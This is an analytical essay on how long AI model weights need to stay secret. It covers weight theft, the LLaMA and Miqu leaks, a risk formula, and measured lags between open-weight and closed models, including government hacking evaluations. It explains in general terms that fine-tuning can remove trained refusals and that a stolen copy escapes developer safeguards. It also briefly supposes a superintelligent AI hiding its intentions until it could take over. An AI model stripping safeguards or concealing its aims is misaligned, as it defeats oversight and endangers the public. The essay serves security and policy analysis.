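# How long AI model weights need to stay secret

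## What model weights are and what a thief gains from them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest models over the internet but keep the weights on machines they control, partly to protect an expensive product and partly because they worry that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments might misuse a copy. How long that secrecy stays useful is a separate question from how well the companies keep it, and depends partly on what a thief could do with the weights.

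### From text to a file of numbers

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer then feeds in text, cut into pieces called tokens (four tokens make about three words), and has the model predict each next token. For each weight, the training software uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would have improved the prediction. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch of text.

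*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes one such run at Meta, which was small by today's standards but is well documented. The largest model had 65 billion weights. Its training run used 1.4 trillion tokens, 4 million per step, so the software adjusted the weights about 350,000 times. This took roughly 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so this run took 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

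A second, much smaller stage of training turns this text predictor into an assistant. For the next model in the family, described in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied 27,540 example answers and more than a million judgements about which of two answers was better. In this stage, a model also learns to decline requests such as those for bomb-making instructions. Because this training adjusts the same weights as the first stage, the refusals are part of the weights themselves, and more training can remove them.

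The size of the file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 16 bits per weight, the largest LLaMA takes about 130 gigabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each, which should take 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip-rental company Lambda, presumably because it includes scaling factors and some parts stored at higher precision.

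A 1.56-terabyte file fits on one consumer hard drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours. At the time of Claude 2, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", which was also in the terabyte range.

### What it takes to run a copy

The main requirement is memory. A chip can only compute quickly with weights it can access quickly, so the whole file has to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion weights as active for any one token, which reduces the computation needed. But the selection changes from token to token, so all 2.8 trillion must be loaded. The usual server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.13 terabytes in total. That is too little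 for the file, but two servers have enough.

Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more chips for good performance. But within days of the release, a user posted on the company's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that they had run it on two servers with sixteen H200 chips. The model took 13 minutes to start. It produced 16.8 tokens, or about twelve words, a second for a single request, and about 147 tokens a second in total when 54 requests ran at once. One of the two serving programs the user tried was unusable on these chips because of a memory bug, and the other needed two fixes beyond the official instructions. Running a frontier-sized model therefore takes skill, but one experienced engineer with two servers can be enough.

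That engineer had help from Moonshot, which published a technical report with the weights and some of the low-level software for running the model efficiently (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). A thief who takes only the weights of a secret model gets none of this. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight theft is the standard reference, names two things such a thief still needs: chips to run the model, and the architecture, meaning the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is a modest obstacle, because a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, called these extra requirements "fairly small potatoes" beside the job of producing the weights. The Kimi K3 report suggests this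 is right for any organised group, though without documentation and software the group could plausibly need weeks where the user on Hugging Face needed days.

Training a model also costs far more than running it. RAND's figures, which are old but still illustrate the gap, are $78 million to train GPT-4, nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

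### What theft gives, and what it leaves behind

A user of a closed model sends each request to the developer's computers, where the developer can read it, filter it, refuse it or ban the account. Ordinary users seldom encounter these controls, but Moonshot did when it tested rival models on 80 in-house programming tasks, some involving computer security. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back on 14 of the tasks, and the cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 10. A thief who runs a stolen copy on their own machines avoids these controls, because the developer cannot see the requests and there is no account to ban.

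The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the weights, and a thief can train those away. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo made both points and concluded that "there's almost nothing to stop an actor" who has the weights from abusing the model.

The thief may also train the model further, either to specialise it for a task its developer would never have supported or to use it as the base for new models, which costs far less than training from scratch. Legitimate developers often do this with public weights. Researchers at Stanford built a chatbot called Alpaca on LLaMA within weeks of its release, and the French company Mistral began with the weights of Llama 2 when it wanted a strong model quickly for its first customers.

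The limits of what a thief gains matter just as much for how long weights need to stay secret. A copied file stays as it was on the day of the theft. When the developer releases a better version a few months later, the thief has to break in again to get it, unless he still has access to the developer's systems.

The file contains the result of training but not what a thief would need to repeat it: the training data, the code and the knowledge of which ideas failed. Nevo lists these as separate assets that need their own protection. A thief with just the weights can modify this model but has only a partial idea of how to make the next one.

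A thief who wants to use the model at scale also needs a lot of chips. In the Kimi K3 test, sixteen chips served 54 requests at a time. At that rate, a million simultaneous requests would take about 300,000 chips. Newer hardware and better tuning would greatly reduce that number (the test had not reached the limit of its own two servers), but it would still be a national-scale investment. The need for chips would seriously constrain a government that wants to run half its economy on a stolen model, but not someone who wants help with a single attack.

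### Closed and open release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so others can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 or any Llama model from the second generation on, has weights that anyone may download. Customers of a closed model depend on the developer's prices, rules and continued existence. Avoiding that dependence is much of the appeal of open-weight models for researchers and small companies.

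Closed and open-weight models differ most in how much control the developer has after a mistake. If a closed model turns out to help with something terrible, its developer can quickly change it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but everyone who downloaded the old one still has it and can pass it on. The developer can't recall those copies, because each works as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

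For the same reason, a thief posting the weights online has much the same effect as the developer releasing them openly. This has happened twice with models that were near the best available at the time.

### Two leaks

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers, whose applications it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a link to the full download appeared on the message board 4chan on March 3. The download was a torrent, a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to remove. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It filed takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but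 the torrents were not affected. In June, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Mark Zuckerberg in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) that the model would now always be available to bad actors, whereas a centralised model could be adapted in response to abuse.

The leaked model remained the best of its kind for about another month. In July, a little over four months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 as a free download for anyone. Its largest version beat the largest LLaMA in all eight groups of tests that Meta reported. It scored 68.9 to LLaMA's 63.4 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 37.5 to 30.7 on programming.

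The second leak came from a customer. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that a user named "Miqu Dev" posted an unexplained model on Hugging Face around January 28, 2024, and that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most tests and lost only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. He commented on the page that the poster might consider attribution, but did not ask for the model to be removed.

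This one lasted less than three months. On April 18 Meta (2024) released the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and in Meta's own trials, as DAIR.AI's summary *Llama 3* records, human raters preferred it to Mistral Medium, the commercial model that the leaked one most resembled. By early May, LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024) was trying to explain why Llama 3 had risen to the top of the English rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better. (No test in these sources sets Llama 3 against the leaked file itself, so "surpassed" is an inference here, if a fairly safe one.)

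Neither case shows much about how to defend a well-guarded model, because Meta was giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo put it to Rodriguez and Harris, and Mistral had been relaxed about its own file. The leaked models also weren't the strongest in the world. Llama 2 scored 68.9 on MMLU, while GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, scored 86.4. Public models had therefore caught up with the leaked model but were still well behind the best closed one. They would take longer to match a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and how much longer has to be measured.

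William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaked weights, because open models were catching up quickly and people knew how to train them. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights are less valuable because the next generation of models will soon surpass them. Nevo answered that it depends on the use. In economic competition between countries, they are less valuable, although a theft might still give a country years of advantage. He was more worried about somebody using a model "to do something terrible", and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the developer has a better model a few months later.

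Nevo is right about the developer's next model, which the same security still protects. But Falcon is talking about what happens once anyone can download an equally capable model. An attacker then no longer needs the stolen copy, and guarding the original protects nobody from him. Governments classify many of their secrets for decades because a warhead design is about as dangerous after thirty years as after one. A frontier model may be surpassed within a year, which raises the question of how long its secrecy matters.

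## How to calculate when a stolen model stops adding risk

A theft adds risk only if it lets the thief do harm he could not have done otherwise. The calculation therefore compares the harm an actor could do with the stolen model to the harm he could do with models he can download, rent or train himself. This difference shrinks as other models catch up. The model's confidentiality horizon is the time until the difference is too small to matter.

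### The harm a theft adds

Count the model's age in months from the end of its training, and suppose that an actor first has usable weights at age t₀. Write h(t) for the harm per month that he would do, on average, with the stolen model at age t, and s(t) for the harm per month that he would do anyway. The risk added by the theft is the difference between them, summed from the theft onwards:

R(t₀) = ∫ [h(t) − s(t)] dt, from t = t₀ to infinity

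Either of two events brings the difference down to zero. The actor may obtain, without theft, another model that is equally capable for his purpose, so that s(t) rises to meet h(t). Or defences may make the capability harmless, for example because software makers have fixed the flaws the model could find, so that both terms fall to zero. After the earlier of these dates, the stolen model gives the thief nothing extra.

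The variable t₀ is the model's age when the thief can first use the weights. That may be weeks after he copies them, if he has to write his own software to run them, or years after, if he copied them in encrypted form.

The harm a criminal would do without the stolen weights is seldom zero, even on the first day after the theft. He may still have weaker open-weight models, search engines and an account with the developer. If the developer already sells access to the model, the theft adds only the harm that the developer's safeguards would have stopped. The harm he would do without the weights is also the hardest term to measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists nearly the same question as unresolved, namely how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

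### A toy example

Suppose an actor would do one unit of harm a month with the model and none without it, leaving out defences for now. Until a substitute arrives, the chance of one arriving in the next month is always the same, and the mean wait is 6 months. The probability that the actor still has no substitute when the model is t months old is then e^(−t/6), where e is about 2.718. A theft on day one adds 6 units of harm on average. A theft at 18 months adds 6 × e⁻³, or about 0.3 units, 5% as much.

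Suppose instead that the substitute always arrives 12 months after the model. A theft on day one adds 12 units, a theft at 6 months adds 6, and a theft after 12 months adds nothing.

| Age of model at theft | Share of day-one risk: constant rate, mean wait 6 months | Share of day-one risk: fixed lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 37% | 50% |
| 12 months | 14% | 0% |
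| 18 months | 5% | 0% |

These invented numbers show that the average wait is a poor guide to the horizon. If secrecy stops mattering once a theft would add less than 5% of the day-one risk, it stops mattering after 11.4 months with the fixed lag and after 18 months with the constant rate. The constant rate gives a longer horizon, even though its average wait is half as long, because a substitute occasionally comes very late.

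The 5% is itself an average. In 95 out of 100 cases a substitute has arrived by month 18 and the theft adds nothing at all. In the other five nobody has caught up, the expected wait is still six months, and the theft is as bad as it would have been on day one. A developer planning its security in advance has to work with the average, but at month 18 it can look at which models are available and see which case it is in. (A capability that nobody has matched for a year and a half may also be an unusually hard one to match, so the true remaining wait could well be longer than six months.)

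A more dangerous model needs to stay secret for longer, though not in proportion. If the tolerable added risk is fixed, each tenfold increase in the possible harm lengthens the time the model must stay secret by 6 × ln 10 months, or about 14 months, at this constant rate.

Defences shorten the period during which a stolen model adds risk. Suppose defences also arrive at a constant rate, independently of substitutes, with a mean wait of 12 months. The combined rate is then 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 per month, so the mean wait for whichever comes first is 4 months. A theft on day one now adds 4 units of harm instead of 6, and a theft at 18 months adds about 1% of that.

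### Different thieves, different clocks

The toy example has only one thief. A rival state's laboratory, a criminal group and an individual would each wait a different time for a substitute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of why. A developer's money first buys computation, at a rate that depends on the hardware of the day, and the computation then produces performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms of the day. If i is the investment, f_h the hardware step and f_a the algorithm step, performance is

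p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both steps improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so those already ahead can advance further. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had earlier described the same two effects for training data. In one example from Pilz and colleagues' paper, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

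The paper then compares when three actors reach an unnamed "Capability X". A company with a huge budget reaches it first, a firm with a moderate budget later, and an individual last, when the big company is already far beyond it. In this scenario, a stolen copy keeps its extra value longest for the individual.

This reasoning assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues go on to relax these assumptions. Dropping the first two lengthens the wait until a stolen model stops adding risk, because leading developers' budgets have grown quickly (about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020, reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4) and these developers have largely stopped publishing their methods. Dropping the third can make the wait much shorter, because when a company publishes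 its weights, everyone immediately has a substitute.

For small actors, publication matters most. A criminal group is not going to train a frontier model, so a stolen model adds risk in its hands until somebody releases one that is as good. That takes less than a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and has taken four months on average since January 2026 according to the research group Epoch AI. The same date applies to an individual. He may be unable to afford the servers for the released model, but then he could not have run a stolen model of the same size either. A state laboratory can also train its own substitute, so a stolen model may stop adding to its capabilities before anyone releases an equivalent.

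A substitute also has to be good at what the thief wants to do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as how well a model predicts text, from capabilities, such as being able to solve coding problems. A capability can appear suddenly even when performance improves smoothly, so an open-weight model that is only slightly worse on average may lack the one dangerous capability the thief needs. A thief who needs only a narrow biological tool, however, may find a substitute long before a general model catches up. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did.

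### Being ahead and being able

The type of harm matters as much as the type of thief. Some harms are relative, meaning they depend on the thief competing with someone else and having a better model than he would otherwise have. Harms from economic and military competition between states are mostly relative. Other harms are absolute, meaning they require only a model that is good enough. For example, a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after its developer has released better models.

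In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Sella Nevo said that newer models make stolen weights less valuable for strategic competition but no less dangerous for abuse.

A relative harm fades faster than an absolute one even when the lag is the same. For example, a state laboratory that is 12 months behind the leader could steal the leader's newest model on day one. The theft would initially move it forward by 12 months, but its own researchers would keep working, so at age t the stolen model would be only 12 − t months ahead of what they would have built anyway. If the harm is proportional to that advantage, a theft at age t₀ adds total risk proportional to (12 − t₀)²/2. A theft at six months therefore adds a quarter of the day-one risk, compared with half for an absolute harm.

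The assumption of proportional harm will often be wrong. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum contests, such as high-speed trading or a lawsuit, a tiny lead can bring most of the reward. In such a contest, the last month of an advantage may be worth as much as the first. They also describe performance ceilings, where existing systems already do a task about as well as anyone needs. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so stealing a better program gives nobody a useful lead.

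Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that attackers and defenders compete with each other and need the best AI available, so cheaper access to older capabilities doesn't help them much. This seems right for much of hacking. Software companies can use a newer model to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them with an older one, so a stolen hacking model loses value as defenders improve, which the formula counts as defences arriving. Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that even a much better protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak model. So the harm from a pathogen depends almost entirely on the stolen model's absolute capability, while the harm from a cyberattack also depends partly on how that model compares with the defenders' models.

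### Using the delay

If substitutes will arrive anyway, secrecy can only postpone an absolute harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks how to use the delay. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the best models at any given time. These keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to build them. A fixed-capability target covers every model above a certain level, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly, so the number of people to watch grows until no government can watch them all without becoming very intrusive.

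Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI has developed this way, unlike real nuclear technology. She says that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

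She concludes that keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely is the wrong goal, and that society should instead use the "adaptation buffer", the time between when we know a capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, governments and companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid and water system operators improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. In the formula, adaptation lowers h(t) for everyone, including a thief.

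People can lengthen the buffer by using better testing and forecasting to start preparing earlier, or by delaying the spread of the capability. Toner supports limited efforts at delay. Protecting weights fits among these efforts because a theft gives whoever gets the copy the capability before the buffer would otherwise have ended. She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough, since several threats might arrive at once, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

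RAND has since turned the argument about falling costs into an economic model, in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026). In the model, an actor wants a capability if its value exceeds the cost of acquiring it, so more actors want it as the cost falls. The difference between this private demand and the amount of access that the authorities will tolerate is the number of actors they have to stop, and stopping them becomes more expensive as that number grows.

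Sytsma's main result is that controls can weaken even when the policy stays the same, because a measure that worked against ten actors may fail against a thousand. The controls collapse only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Sytsma recommends choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly with the number of actors, and using the time gained to control the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory materials, which may remain scarce after capable models have become common.

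Export controls and similar measures raise the cost of acquiring a capability, so they mainly affect actors for whom it is only just worth having. Security for weights should work the same way. For example, a criminal group willing to pay $50 million for a capability would steal the model if theft cost $20 million and training cost $500 million. If better security raised the cost of theft to $100 million, the group would have to wait until it could train an equivalent model for $50 million. That would take about two years if training costs fell by two-thirds a year, or less if someone published an equally good model first. A state that values the capability at $5 billion would still pay the $100 million to steal it.

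Theft would have to cost more than training to change the state's decision. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage proposes a similar goal for weight security, which is to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. Recreating a model gets cheaper every year, so the protection needed to meet that standard falls as the model ages.

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was partly answering people who think weights are hardly worth protecting because rivals reproduce them so quickly. He argues that some weights will always be worth protecting, including those of the most expensive new models and of models trained on very sensitive data. The calculation doesn't apply to the second group. If a model has memorised military secrets, stealing it is just as harmful when an equally capable model is public, so its weights have to stay secret for as long as the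 data does.

### Harm that happens only once

The formula adds up harm month by month, which suits fraud or extortion. A pandemic is different, because a group that wants to cause one may need to succeed only once.

Suppose such a group will attack as soon as it has a capable enough model. It could steal one at month 3 or download a substitute at month 12. If no defences arrive in between, the theft brings the attack forward by nine months but does not determine whether it happens. If a vaccine or an effective screening system is ready at month 8, an attack with the stolen model causes a catastrophe, while a later attack with the substitute would fail. For a patient attacker, the added probability of catastrophe is therefore the probability that defences arrive after the theft but before the substitute. With the toy rates used earlier (mean waits of 12 months for defences and 6 for substitutes),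 this is about 33% for a theft on day one and about 7% for a theft at six months.

If nobody is building defences, the probability is zero. Secrecy alone only delays an attacker who is willing to wait. The delay has some value, since the police may catch him or he may lose interest, but much less than the monthly formula gives. This is a good reason to take Toner's buffer seriously, even if one disagrees with her about nonproliferation.

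Small early attacks might also prompt people to build defences sooner. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react strongly once something has gone wrong. He expects criminal hacking, and probably bioterrorism, to get worse gradually enough that a limited first incident will provoke a response. His argument is weaker for bioterrorism, as he partly admits, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small incident before a very large one. He does not apply it to a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would have good reason to hide its intentions until it could win, so defences built after its first attack would come too late.

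### One theft, many users

The formula also covers only one actor, but a thief can pass the file on. If he posts it online, everyone able to run it gets the capability at once. Suppose each of a hundred groups would have a 1% chance per month of carrying out an attack if it had the model. The chance of at least one attack in a given month is 1% if one group has the model and about 63% if all hundred do. For harms that add up, such as fraud, a hundred times as many users could cause a hundred times the harm, which would lengthen the horizon by about 28 months in the toy example with a constant rate.

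The risks from separate thefts can't simply be added together, because once a model's weights are public, a second theft gives nothing new to anyone who can download them. The same is true if an equally capable model leaks from another company, so one developer's secrecy reduces risk less when its competitors have poor security.

Whether a thief would share the weights depends on who stole them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks that an activist might post them on principle, but that a government probably would not, because being caught would damage its diplomatic relations. The developer could recognise its model by, for instance, training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. A government might sell copies to other states, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that they would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months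 behind. A short lag therefore reduces the motive for theft as well as the harm it does.

### When theft speeds up the substitutes

A stolen model can help people build substitutes, which the calculation so far has ignored. Meta released Llama 2 a little over four months after LLaMA leaked. If the leak hastened that release, some of the harm that people could do with Llama 2 in its first months also resulted from the leak. To count that harm, the calculation has to use the date when a substitute would have arrived without the theft. If it used the actual date, a theft would look less harmful because it had spread the capability faster.

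The effect could be much larger if the stolen model can do AI research. Banerjee imagines a country that steals an unreleased model and uses it to make its own research five times faster. Even a doubling would matter to the laboratory in the earlier example, which is 12 months behind. In the 12 months it would otherwise have needed to match the stolen model, it would make 24 months' worth of progress, ending the year 12 months ahead of where it would have been. Even if it would have had an equally good research model of its own by then, so that the stolen one no longer makes it any faster, it would keep that gain. The relative harm therefore continues after the substitute arrives, whereas in the simple calculation it fell to zero.

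How much of this speed-up a thief could get is uncertain. Banerjee expects the weights alone to reveal few of the developer's research methods, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents that a thief could extract. The thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model and test the ideas it produces at the same time, so a laboratory short of chips would gain less than one mainly short of good researchers.

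## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People who can't train a frontier model have to wait for someone to publish the weights of a comparable one. Researchers estimate this wait, called the capability lag, by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests and comparing when each kind reached a given level. Their estimates range from about two to ten months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between capabilities, but a surprising amount comes from how researchers measure the lag.

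### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. In May 2026, it ran the same analysis for the year so far and found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

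For the newer figure, Epoch AI calculated a lag for each day from January 1 to May 28. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

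Converting the points into time gives an even longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that pace, a rise of 8 points takes about seven months. For deciding when a stolen model has lost its value, six or seven months seems a better estimate of the lag than four, because a model with a 5% chance of being as good is a poor substitute.

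The starting date makes a difference too. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore arrived five months after closed models had moved past its level, which is how Epoch counts, but more than eight months after the release of GPT-5, the model it had narrowly beaten. Someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would care about the eight months. (The scores are too uncertain to separate models a point or two apart, so this shows the effect of the method and isn't a good estimate of the lag for GPT-5.)

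Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule. He measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first at least equaled an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
|---|---|---|
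| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model is published, then grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Epoch's daily average includes this growth, but the figures in the table do not.

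All these methods compare an open-weight model with earlier closed models that it has already matched. A developer deciding how long to guard a new model needs to know how long an open-weight model will take to match it, and for the newest models that hasn't happened yet. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index on December 3 with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach 368. The averages include a level only after an open-weight model has matched it, so they can leave out the levels that take longest to match, which lengthen a confidentiality horizon most.

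### Public tests flatter open models

A comparison of benchmark scores found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing it, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. The comparison covers about 110 such crossings.

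The difference probably arises because developers of open-weight models tune them for the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch gives the same reason why its own estimate may be too low. Some of the difference could also come from how the private tests are run. Testers often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private benchmarks also aren't fully private. Even so, bad hosting probably doesn't explain all of a nearly twofold difference.

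Results from unusual tasks also point to the longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one test in which models reason about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs of partly assembled pieces. Closed models led by about seven months. Developers presumably have little reason to train for this test, which makes it a fairer comparison than a famous mathematics exam.

Experience in daily use also supports this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but that they still prefer Fable for their work at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model, and largely to benchmarks being a poor guide to real work. A thief who stole the weights would not get that software, and so would miss part of the advantage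 that customers notice.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that it is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a leading laboratory introduces a new kind of model, and measure how long open-weight models take to match that first model. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but open-weight models took six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the other early leader of the agent era, and three eras are too few to predict a fourth.

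### Measuring the lag in hacking

General indexes average over mathematics, science and programming, but a thief may care about only one ability. Testers have studied hacking most closely. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

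Both ends of the newer range come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded non-expert could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

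The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could read and write up to 100 million tokens in each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls might lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

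The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. An attempt on the network that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help with tasks the weaker model sometimes completes, but not with steps it never gets past.

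AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI (2026) found the model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking and to GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall ability. On these tests, it was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. The lag can differ by a couple of months between abilities of the same model, in either direction.

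### What an average hides

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023.

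A jump like this hardly affects the lag at first. If an open-weight model in July equals the best closed model of February, it is five months behind, however much closed models have improved since. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months comes from comparing open-weight models with closed models from before the jump, and AISI warned that it was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

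A joint test of Kimi K3 by the two institutes showed the size of the jump the same month, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes take the single success as evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

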